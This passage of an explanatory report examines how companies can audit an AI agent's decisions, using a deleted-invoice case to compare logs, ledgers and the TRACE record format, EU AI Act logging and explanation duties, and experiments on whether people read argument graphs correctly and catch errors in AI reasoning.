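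On the longest benchmark, checking eight policies with the ledger took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading the log each time. The ledger used slightly more tokens than rereading for a single policy, but fewer once there were two or three policies to check, depending on the benchmark.

The ledgers could miss evidence in long tool outputs and in the content of messages, and they failed when they didn't record who took each action. In the deletion case, a summary of about 1,100 tokens might lose the fact that an invoice number was missing from a long archive listing. A summary is also weak evidence that something, such as a search, did not happen, since the writer may have left it out. A company could use ledgers to pick out suspicious deletions, but it should keep the full logs so that it can investigate them.

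### A record before every lasting change

Logs and ledgers describe what an agent has done. Chang and Chang (2026) propose *TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), whose central rule is that an agent may not make a durable change until a record with a verdict exists. In the deletion case, the deletion tool would not run until it received such a record.

The record has a fixed, versioned format that programs can exchange. It contains the claim, the kind of reasoning the claim requires, the evidence, the assumptions that link the evidence to the claim, the tests and any failures, the evidence still missing, and the verdict. It also has a place for objections and how the agent resolved them, so an argument graph could be part of it.

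Chang and Chang illustrate the rule with a flood rescue. A prediction program reports with confidence that a planned route will work, but its own reliability scores contradict this. The system therefore postpones the commitment and requests one more observation, which a drone supplies. It then adds a revised claim, keeps the first one in the record, and approves a different route.

The deletion agent could follow the same steps:

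1. It claims that all the recent invoices are in the archive and cites the export log as evidence.
2. It lists a count of the archive as missing evidence and postpones the deletion.
3. The count returns two invoices out of three.
4. It adds this result as a revision and withdraws the claim. The original claim stays in the record, so a later reader can see what the agent believed at each point.

The second step matters most, because this format, unlike a graph, at least has a field for missing evidence. But an agent that never thought of a count would leave the field empty, and a reader couldn't tell whether nothing was missing or nobody had considered the question. The critical questions described earlier could help, and Chang and Chang's design provides for them.

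TRACE has no performance results yet. Chang and Chang describe the flood case as an illustration and leave evaluation to future work. They also warn that the scores in a record measure compliance with the declared TRACE policy, not the quality of the reasoning. A trial would first have to establish whether agents fill in the missing-evidence field usefully.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains duties to log, to keep logs and to explain decisions. The first two apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Answering deletion requests doesn't by itself put an agent in either group, but a similar agent that the same company uses to screen job applicants would probably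 be high-risk.

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, or monitoring its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum contents: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list requires the input only for searches that found a match, but in the deletion case the revealing fact is that a search found too little or never took place.

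*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary technical logs do not meet the Article's requirements where people and AI systems work together. These logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers or oversight that nobody really exercised. A log could show that a manager approved the deletion at 09:14 without showing whether the manager had read anything first.

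Providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them, must both keep the logs they control. Deployers must keep theirs for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to *Record-Keeping*, compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP. Six months may be too short for a case like this one, because a missing invoice might not be noticed until a tax inspector asks for it years later.

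None of these logging duties applies yet. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them without changing their content.

| Duty | Main content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | High-risk systems can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control | The same dates |
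| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with the doubts described below |

High-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order an operator to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power could matter sooner in some investigations. It applies mainly to systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

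The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law may restrict it.

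Article 86 is not in the part of the Act that was postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the amendment, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general application date, so the right to an explanation formally already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems seems broad enough to cover the duty to explain as well. It is doubtful that anyone could enforce the right before then.

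None of these provisions calls for an argument structure. A company could satisfy Article 12, which concerns events, with a log that contains no reasons. Article 86 concerns reasons but leaves their form open. A short extract from an argument graph might explain the main elements of a decision well to a rejected job applicant. It wouldn't explain the system's role, because the graph could be the same whether the agent decided alone or a recruiter decided after reading its advice. The deployer would need the approval entry in the log to explain that role.

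## Whether people read argument graphs as the theory intends

A dispute tree explains a decision only to readers who accept the idea of defence, which is that if B defeats A but C defeats B, A stands again. Researchers call this pattern *simple reinstatement*, and all the standard semantics accept A in it. Experiments on whether people do too have had mixed results, which depend heavily on what the experimenters asked.

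### A rating task with three arguments

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people online, mostly in the UK, and gave each three arguments in this pattern. In one version, argument A was that it won't rain today, B that it will because there are clouds, and C that these are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain. The researchers designed the other version to provoke a bias in favour of natural things. Its argument A was that it doesn't matter whether you drink natural or laboratory-made water, B that natural things are healthier, and C that the two kinds of water are chemically identical. Some participants also saw a graph with arrows from C to B and from B to A. Everyone rated the strength of each argument from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong).

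A participant's ratings complied with simple reinstatement if C was at least as strong as A, and A was stronger than B. The test allows C to be stronger than A because theories differ on whether it should be. Dung's semantics accept both A and C without ranking them. Gradual semantics, which give each argument a number, mostly put C higher because nothing attacks it. One of these, the h-categoriser, calculates an argument's strength as 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the strengths of its attackers. C gets 1, B gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and A gets 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

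Only 10.3% to 16.5% of participants complied, depending on the group. Neither the graph nor the topic made a significant difference. More participants, between 44.4% and 69.8%, followed a looser principle called *void precedence*, under which an argument without attackers must be stronger than any argument that has them. Here that means rating C above both A and B.

Of the 125 ways to rate three arguments on a five-point scale, 20 satisfy simple reinstatement and 30 satisfy void precedence, so someone who answered at random would comply 16% and 24% of the time, respectively. The participants were therefore well above chance on void precedence but no better than chance on reinstatement.

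| Version | Graph shown | Participants | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | No | 116 | 2.30 | 3.16 | 4.14 |
| Weather | Yes | 398 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 4.12 |
| Water | No | 400 | 2.36 | 3.32 | 3.67 |
| Water | Yes | 133 | 2.47 | 3.32 | 3.57 |

A technical error made the groups unequal in size, and two fell short of the 197 people that the researchers had calculated each group needed for a good chance of detecting a small effect. The study could therefore have missed a slight benefit from the graph. A large benefit is unlikely, because the averages with and without the graph never differ by more than 0.11.

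On average, every group rated C highest, B second and A last. Petrović and colleagues offer two explanations. B may look like the better argument because it comes with a reason, while A is a bare claim. Or participants may have understood that C weakens B without concluding that this helps A. If the second explanation is right, an officer could agree that the archive answers the objection based on the records policy and still feel that nothing justifies the deletion.

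### Experiments in which defence partly worked

An older experiment gave more encouraging results. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) presented the arguments one at a time. Participants read, for example, that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working, and rated their confidence in that conclusion. They then read that the battery had been changed that day, and finally that the garage was closed, so the battery couldn't have been changed. Average confidence fell after the second argument and partly recovered after the third.

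That study had only 20 participants, but Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021), in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated it with 103 and found the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.61 when A stood alone and 5.21 after all three arguments. A second group of 96 people saw the three arguments together and gave an average of 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. A third group of 110 first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car halts if its battery isn't working. Their confidence was higher throughout, but it didn't fully recover either.

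These experiments track average confidence in one conclusion, whereas the rating task from Petrović and colleagues checked whether each person rated A above B. The average can rise even if many people's ratings don't change, and someone can regain confidence in A while still thinking that B is better argued. In the older examples, A also came with a reason. Together, the results suggest that a defence usually moves people in the right direction, but that they don't fully restore the argument's standing.

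An auditor might not mind the incomplete recovery, because a decision that somebody has challenged and defended deserves a closer look than one that nobody has questioned. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that people can think of many objections to any argument but hold them back for the sake of the experiment until the experimenter raises one. If so, reading about B might prompt an officer to think of objections such as D. But Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues designed their second and third experiments partly to test this idea and found no evidence for it.

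### What graphs and tutorials change

Graphs have helped people comply with other principles. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanović (2022) gave 16 rating tasks to 98 master's students in Belgrade (96 in the abstract). All of them saw two to four arguments in words, and 57 also saw the graph. The table shows the average share of responses that complied with each principle.

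| Principle | What it requires | Words only | Words and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Void precedence | Arguments without attackers rank above those with attackers | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality | Arguments without attackers get the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |
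| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs with the same structure get the same ranking, whatever the topic | 24.9% | 63.5% |

The group with graphs did better on all 44 items, and significantly better on 27. The largest gain was in recognising that two disputes on different topics have the same structure. This could help a reviewer check whether an agent treats similar requests alike.

The experiment doesn't conflict with the poor results on defence, because simple reinstatement was not among the five principles, but it does conflict with the later finding that a graph made no difference to void precedence. Preparation most likely explains the difference. The students in Belgrade first worked through a tutorial with three examples, each in words and as a graph, and then answered control questions. The online participants got no tutorial, spent an average of 100 seconds on the whole study, and may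 not have known what the arrows stood for. Even after the tutorial, only about three-quarters of the students picked the correct graph for a text from three options.

*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) reports two studies. The first covered the principles in the table (with anonymity as a single principle) and again found that graphs helped. They helped most among people who scored well on cognitive reflection, the tendency to question answers that come to mind quickly. The second study added simple reinstatement, but graphs did not help with it. A short tutorial significantly improved performance on several principles. Drawing the graph themselves also helped people who had only the words.

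Participants still had difficulty with simple reinstatement, and Teovanović and colleagues suspect that participants understand defence considerably differently from the researchers. This difficulty matters more for dispute trees than the successes do, because a tree consists of one defence after another. A reader could follow all the principles in the table and still misread the tree for the deletion request.

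### Accepting, rejecting or leaving undecided

In other experiments, participants give a verdict on each argument instead of a rating, which is closer to the theory's labels of "in", "out" and "undecided". Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in the technical report of *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, had 61 undergraduates imagine an island with buried treasure, where islanders say where to dig and which other islanders not to trust. If one islander calls another untrustworthy, arguments based on the first islander's word attack those based on the second's. The two versions of the questionnaire had 12 graphs with 60 arguments in total, and also presented every argument in words. Participants learned from examples what the arrows mean, answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups and then gave a final answer.

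The researchers compared the final answers with six semantics. Grounded and CF2 semantics matched the most answers, 74.97% and 75.46% respectively, and the difference was not significant. Preferred semantics matched 68.42%, and guessing would have matched about a third.

CF2 drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. It divides the graph into clusters in which every argument can reach every other along the arrows, and starts with the clusters that no outside argument attacks. In each cluster it accepts as many arguments as possible without accepting two that conflict, then removes whatever those arguments attack in later clusters.

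Suppose that in the deletion case three other policies overrule one another in a circle, and each would exempt the file from the records policy. Grounded and preferred semantics accept none of these arguments, because no policy in the circle can defend itself, so they leave deletion undecided. CF2 accepts any one of the three policies, and each of them defeats B, so it accepts deletion in every case. Many people would probably reason the same way.

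The good result for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who always answered "undecided" would have matched it 80% of the time, more often than the participants did. Cramer and Guillaume think a good number of participants did choose "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. They excluded 12 people whose answers were often inconsistent and divided the other 49 into 22 who may have used this shortcut and 27 who at least sometimes did not. Among those 27, CF2 matched 79.75% of answers and grounded semantics matched 73.09%.

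The finding that 86.7% of answers were coherent also supports the idea of defence. The researchers called an answer coherent if it fitted the same person's other answers under rules that all six semantics share, including the rule that an argument must be accepted if all its attackers are rejected. But many "undecided" answers also pass this test, so the figure doesn't measure how often people accepted an argument because another argument defended it.

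Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, conclude that such findings cast some doubt on principles such as defence and reinstatement. They propose SCF2, a variant of CF2 that fits the answers from the island study better than any existing semantics. It would need a test on new answers, since they developed it with these results in view. Its resemblance to the way people judge is also not enough reason for a company to adopt it, because rules of this kind can approve a deletion even though no policy in its favour has a complete defence, as the example with the circle of policies shows.

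Prior knowledge also affects people's verdicts. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, had 161 people each read one of eight short texts, without graphs. In one, a politician predicts that a region will become poorer if it gains independence, and an economist presents a document that contradicts this. Most readers sided with the economist, as the formal theory predicts. When the text added that newer research disputed the document, the theory no longer settled who was right, and 68.4% of readers said they couldn't tell.

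The theory did worse on a text about a romantic relationship, where only 16% of readers chose the predicted "cannot determine" and 48% sided with the first speaker. Each text had only about 20 readers, so these percentages are rough. Readers also used outside knowledge on other texts. One wouldn't choose between two weather forecasts on the grounds that forecasts are notoriously inaccurate. In these extended texts, the added argument was supposed to produce a deadlock rather than restore the first speaker's claim, so the results don't test simple reinstatement.

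### Different readings of the same text

A mismatch between people's answers and the theory doesn't prove that people reason badly, because, as Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out, participants may have a different graph in mind from the experimenters. In the car example, A rests on the assumption that the battery isn't working, and B's conclusion is that it is. The experimenters draw an arrow from B to A, but the two statements contradict each other, so a reader could just as well think that A also counts against B. The same goes for B and C.

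An extra arrow from A to B would not change the result, since C would still defeat B. But if B and C attack each other, neither defeats the other, so grounded semantics no longer accepts A, and only one of the two preferred sets includes it. People who read the text this way would be right to lower their confidence in A. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some participants interpreted attacks as mutual.

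People also add their own information when they picture a situation. A reader may think that Alex could have changed the battery at home, in which case the closed garage proves little. To distinguish such additions from faulty reasoning, the paper recommends separately asking other participants which arguments attack which.

The objection applies less clearly to the rating task, where about half the participants saw a graph with the intended arrows but complied no more often. They had no tutorial, however, so they may have ignored or misunderstood the arrows. The island study is least affected by this problem because its attacks all concern somebody's trustworthiness, which people tend to read as going in one direction, and its made-up setting leaves little room for outside knowledge.

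The same ambiguity can arise in an audit. An officer who knows the records policy well may think it overrides the archive exception, and so see an attack from B to C that isn't in the agent's graph. The officer's answer would count as an error in an experiment, but in an audit it may mean that somebody translated the policy wrongly. The company should check for this before deciding that the officer needs training.

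Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also ask whether findings about how people argue can settle how they ought to argue. People are bad at reasoning with probabilities, but nobody regards that as a reason to give up probability theory. Still, the researchers think a standard of reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people and shouldn't be too hard to follow. A company can therefore keep the grounded rule even if it doesn't match its officers' intuitions, as long as the officers can learn to apply it.

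### What a strength rating measures

A person who rates an argument's strength may be judging whether its conclusion is true, how well its reasons support that conclusion, or whether the argument survives the attacks on it. A dispute tree concerns only the last. Someone could rate "it won't rain today" as weak because it gives no reason, and still answer correctly if asked whether the objection about the clouds has been defeated. The low compliance with reinstatement therefore suggests that people don't spontaneously follow a defence when asked how strong an argument is, but it is poor evidence that they can't.

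Some of the principles would even penalise good auditing. Nothing in the agent's record attacks C, so maximality requires an officer to give it the top rating. An officer who has seen exports fail would rate C lower, and rightly, because an invoice is missing. Vesic and colleagues consider maximality too strong, because people don't necessarily agree fully with an argument just because nothing attacks it.

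A better test would ask participants to work out the effect of a change, such as whether the record would still support deletion if C were removed, or which arguments the program would accept if D were added. The correct answers depend only on the arrows, so a participant's opinion of invoices or export logs shouldn't matter. The earlier experiment on choosing explanations comes closer to this than a rating does, since participants had to pick out an argument's defenders, but it didn't ask them about changes.

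### Proofs as trees or as text

If people find trees hard to interpret, a company might give them the same reasoning in prose. The closest evidence comes from research on proofs in description logics, which computer scientists use to define concepts in areas such as medicine. These proofs contain no attacks, so the research can help with choosing a format but not with judging whether readers understand how one argument defends another.

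*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies on how to present such proofs. In the first, 16 students who knew some logic each worked through four proofs, one each as a short tree, a long tree, a short text and a long text, and ranked the formats from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult). The median rank was 1.5 for short trees, 2 for both short texts and long trees, and 3.5 for long texts. Both short formats ranked significantly better than long texts, but short trees had no significant advantage over short texts.

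The later studies were larger and used online surveys, mostly with nonsense words so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. Across the series, most people preferred short proofs in tree form, but they did not answer more questions correctly with them. The researchers had also expected people with more experience of logic to do better with one format and beginners with another, but found no evidence of this. In the second study, scores on a general reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in how well people handled logical tasks.

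*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports four further studies, which compare kinds of explanation rather than comparing trees with text. In one, 63 computer science students judged which statements follow from a list of others. Before each task, some saw an explanation of why a similar statement doesn't follow, either as a counterexample or as a list of additions that would make it follow. The average scores out of 24 were 21.5 with counterexamples, 20.8 with the lists and 21.2 with no explanation. The tasks were too easy to reveal much of a difference, and the study had fewer than half the participants it needed.

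People nevertheless liked having explanations. In interviews with 18 users of Protégé, a program for editing such definitions, 16 preferred the lists of additions to no explanation at all, and 15 said the same of counterexamples. A list of what would have to be true for the answer to change is also close to what an officer needs when looking for D. But the interviews only collected opinions about usefulness and didn't measure whether the explanations improved the users' work.

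Another of these studies used a comprehension test that people could pass without looking at the proof. Participants explored a proof by clicking to open its steps, then filled in five blanks in a summary. A video had already taught them about half the steps of one proof. The researchers expected this to save time and clicks, but among the 95 people in the analysis it saved neither. The researchers then repeated the study with seven people who knew some logic, and learned from interviews that the wording of the summary was enough to pass the test. Some participants had also opened every step because they didn't trust the video.

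A company that surveys its officers about an audit tool could run into the same problem. If the officers say they prefer trees, the company has a good reason to offer them, since people may be more willing to use a format they like. But this preference isn't evidence that trees help the officers understand the decisions better.

### Training compliance staff

These experiments suggest that a company shouldn't assume officers will find a graph's meaning obvious. A short course could explain what an arrow means and work through the deletion case, including the step where defeating B restores A. Officers could then draw graphs from policy texts. Tutorials and drawing have both improved performance on some principles, but there is no good evidence yet that either teaches people to follow a defence, so the company would have to test for that separately.

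Questions about changes to the graph would make a better test than ratings or a fill-in-the-blank summary. The test should include decisions without a complete defence, because otherwise an officer could pass by approving everything. It should also include decisions that the grounded rule clearly accepts, because an officer who uses the shortcut from the island study, treating every contested argument as undecided, would send them all to somebody else for review.

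A program computes the labels, so officers don't need to learn how. They need to understand that the acceptance of A depends on C, so that they know to check the archive. Training should therefore separate the question of whether the defence works if its premises are true from the question of whether they are true. It shouldn't leave officers thinking that doubting C for good reasons is a mistake.

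It is hard to predict from these samples how compliance officers would do in such a test. The 98 Belgrade participants were special education students who took part for course credit, and 91 of them were women. Other studies used undergraduates, the researchers' personal contacts or people paid to answer online surveys. No participants were held accountable for a decision afterwards, and none could check a premise in a database.

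Officers might do better because they have more time, know the policies and have a professional reason to be careful. But they might also answer from what they already know instead of from the graph, as readers of the weather forecasts seem to have done. A company could find out by testing a small group of its own officers in person. Borgwardt and colleagues recommend supervised studies with a pilot beforehand, because an experimenter who is present can notice when somebody has misunderstood the task.

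## Whether seeing the graph helps reviewers catch errors

After reading an argument graph, an officer may like it, trust the agent more, or notice that the agent made a mistake. An audit depends on noticing mistakes, but many studies of explanations measure only liking and trust, which a questionnaire can capture.

Trusting a system more helps only when the system is right, so researchers distinguish over-trust (following a wrong answer) from under-trust (rejecting a right one). An experiment can measure over-trust only if some of the system's answers are wrong.

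### Graphs and text with the same content

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 204 people in the United States solve puzzles online with the help of a language model's reasoning, which 108 saw as a graph and 96 saw as text. The software derived both versions from the same argument map, so only the presentation differed. The text had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot answer. The graph had nodes for premises, intermediate conclusions and the final conclusion, with different lines for support and objection. Each node showed only a few words, but participants could hover over it to read the full statement.

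About half the participants got verbal puzzles, and the others got visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. An easy verbal puzzle was to work out from a timetable when somebody could have gone to the park, and a hard one was to put seven objects in order from a list of clues. For each of 15 puzzles, participants answered alone, read the model's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer in five of the puzzles, one easy and four hard.

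The table shows how graph readers differed from text readers, in percentage points.

| Outcome | All verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the model's wrong answer | −14.4 | −19.9 | No significant difference reported |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected the model's right answer | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported | +18.6 |

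On hard verbal puzzles, graphs cut over-trust by about 20 points and raised error correction by about 18. They made no significant difference on easy verbal puzzles, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong answer, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. On visual puzzles, people who saw graphs did worse at both levels of difficulty.

A company that chose the format its staff preferred would have chosen the less effective one for both kinds of puzzle. On the verbal puzzles, graph readers were less satisfied than text readers, found the system harder to use and thought they had learned less. On the visual puzzles, graph readers were more satisfied and more engaged, and found the reasoning more helpful. They also spent less time on each visual puzzle, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7 for text readers.

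Some of the dissatisfaction may even be a sign that the graph worked, since noticing an error gives people a reason to be unhappy with the system. One participant in the verbal group complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic."

The benefit also depended on the reader. Wang and colleagues measured need for cognition, a person's tendency to engage in effortful thinking. When they split the verbal group at the median score, graphs reduced over-trust by 19.5 points in the higher-scoring half and made no reliable difference in the other half. Across all the puzzles, graphs also increased under-trust more among higher scorers. Compliance officers may score above average, but a tired officer with 60 decisions to review may not read as carefully as a motivated participant with 15 puzzles and a bonus for correct answers.

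### How far the verbal puzzles resemble policy conflicts

A policy conflict, like the verbal puzzles, consists mostly of statements and what follows from them. The retention rule doesn't protect the file because the invoices are in the archive, just as somebody in a puzzle can't have gone to the park at six because another activity fills that hour. In both cases the reader can check each node against a text. The visual puzzles required people to compare words in a node with details of a picture, and Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to this mismatch. An officer who has to judge a scanned signature or a photograph of damaged goods may face the same difficulty.

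The likeness is weakest for missing arguments. Each puzzle states everything needed to solve it, so a participant can find an omitted clue by rereading the question. In the deletion case, rereading the policies would not reveal D, the invoice missing from the archive. The experiment also gives little evidence about omissions of any kind. Before the experiment, the researchers inspected 60 graphs written to support wrong answers. Ten left out critical evidence, 26 contained false or otherwise faulty evidence, and 30 drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence. The researchers chose the five wrong answers to reflect this mix, so each participant saw perhaps one omission. The main results also don't separate the types of error.

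Errors were also far more common than a company would tolerate, at one puzzle in three. The error rate affects how useful the graph is, because reviewers can also doubt right answers. On the hard verbal puzzles, the share of answers that people correctly followed or rejected rose by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Four of the ten hard puzzles had wrong answers, so a 19.9-point fall in over-trust should by itself have raised that share by about 8 points. The difference implies that people who saw the graph also rejected about 4 points more of the right answers, although this could be chance.

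Suppose both effects carried over to a company whose agent makes 1,000 deletion decisions, 20 of them wrong. With the graph, officers would catch about four more of the wrong decisions but also reject nearly 40 more of the 980 right ones. That might still be worthwhile if a second look takes little time and a lost invoice is expensive, but the company would need to know both numbers to decide.

Finally, participants worked out their own answer before they saw the model's reasoning, but an officer who opens the graph first has no independent answer to compare it with.

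### Students looking for planted errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested error detection more directly. They gave 125 students at two US universities ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, a false fact or a missing step. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats: plain text, highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, a kind of program code, or a graph.

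| Format | Correct judgments | Found the wrong step | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, but the three did not differ significantly in accuracy from one another. The interactive formats shared features that the plain text lacked, including a summary of the problem and colours that linked each number to its source. These features may explain much of the improvement, so a company could perhaps get a similar benefit from a well-designed page of text.

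The first column is also less impressive than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong and a student who marked every one as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Finding the wrong step is a better measure because students can't do it just by marking every solution as wrong. The statistics also need some caution, because the paper prints the same test result for three different outcomes, which is very unlikely to be correct.

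The breakdown by type of error is the most relevant result for an auditor. The formats did not differ significantly for any single type, including missing steps. With about 30 students per format and one example of each type per student, the study could have detected only a large difference. A missing step in a calculation is also easier to find than D, because the student can redo the calculation from the numbers in the question.

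### Trust among citizens and police officers

Experiments with the Dutch police have looked at trust rather than error detection. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, cited earlier, tested a mock version of the tool that advises people who report online trade fraud. Their first experiment, with 717 citizens, compared explanations of the procedure, explanations of the reasons for the advice, and a combination of the two. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second experiment, with 1,005 citizens, examined explanations that tell people what to do to get the outcome they want. From the two experiments together, the researchers conclude that explanations increase trust and make people more likely to follow the advice. They suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain itself.

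If the effort alone raises trust, a poor explanation can raise it as much as a good one. That may be acceptable for a member of the public who wants to know whether the police took their report seriously, but it would be bad in an audit. A neat graph attached to every deletion could make officers more confident even if nobody had counted the invoices.

Professionals reacted differently. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each, based on a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system recommended which of two locations they should go to to intercept the fleeing suspects. Earlier interviews had established which location most officers would choose without advice. After the robbery, for instance, they expected the suspects to head for the motorway. The system recommended either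 that location or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was as follows.

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the officers' professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the advice significantly more when it matched their judgment, and those who trusted it more were also more likely to follow it. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. They were only a sentence or two long, so a fuller argument might have had more effect. Selten and colleagues also acknowledge that a larger sample might reveal a small effect.

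The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers were right to resist advice they disagreed with. It does suggest that a compliance officer who thinks former customers' files should normally be deleted will probably accept the agent's graph quickly, while one who worries about tax records will probably examine C. Reviewers' experience would then help the company catch errors that surprise them, but not errors they share with the agent. If everyone in the department assumes that a completed export means a complete archive, nobody's experience will lead them to question C.

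### Rule conflicts in a game and arguments in a hospital

Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2020), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, tested explanations from a Dung-style argument graph. Their 35 participants steered a character across a grid while eight software agents crossed its path. Written rules decided who had right of way. In the simplest version, the player with the higher rank went first, unless only the other player was on a task. The program represented each rule as an argument that could defeat others. In one of two rounds, it displayed a hint with the winning argument and a losing one.

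Each participant played with two, four or nine rules. Hints improved scores significantly more with nine rules than with two or four. With two rules, people scored better without hints, presumably because they could apply the rules faster than they could read about them. A company might therefore use the graph only for decisions where several policies interact and explain the rest in a single sentence.

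The experiment did not test error detection, because the software agents always applied the rules correctly. Nine of the 12 people who played with nine rules said they relied mainly on the hints. This was sensible in the game, but it would be over-trust with an agent that sometimes overlooks a rule. Relying on the hints was also most common where the rules were hardest to check without help.

Physicians were more reserved about argumentative explanations. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) showed eight neurologists and epilepsy specialists ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. For each case, the physicians gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three computer-generated written arguments. One named the two features that best supported the diagnosis, another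 described what would have pointed to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons for ruling out alternatives.

The physicians found the arguments moderately to highly comprehensible and preferred the simple one based on two supporting features, but most would not have used any of them to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the system was, and they disliked getting the same types of argument for easy and difficult cases. They were not asked to find errors, so the study shows only how much they liked the arguments and how plausible they found them.

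The physicians gave the arguments rather low marks for completeness, which is still encouraging for audits. They had just read the case and written down their own reasons, so they could see what a two-feature argument left out. Before opening the agent's graph, a compliance officer could similarly list the checks that a deletion requires. If the list included a count of the archive, the officer would readily notice that the graph lacked one. However, noticing that an explanation is thin is easier than naming the missing fact, and these physicians were specialists with the whole case report in front of them.

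### What safety engineers learned from structured arguments

For decades, engineers have reviewed safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. They often draw the argument as a diagram, with a main claim such as "this pump is adequately safe for routine use" at the top and supporting claims and evidence below. Most arrows in these diagrams show support, whereas those in Dung's graphs show attacks, but both are meant to let someone else check a conclusion.

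The best-known failure involves the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. According to passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, drawing on the same inquiry, reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

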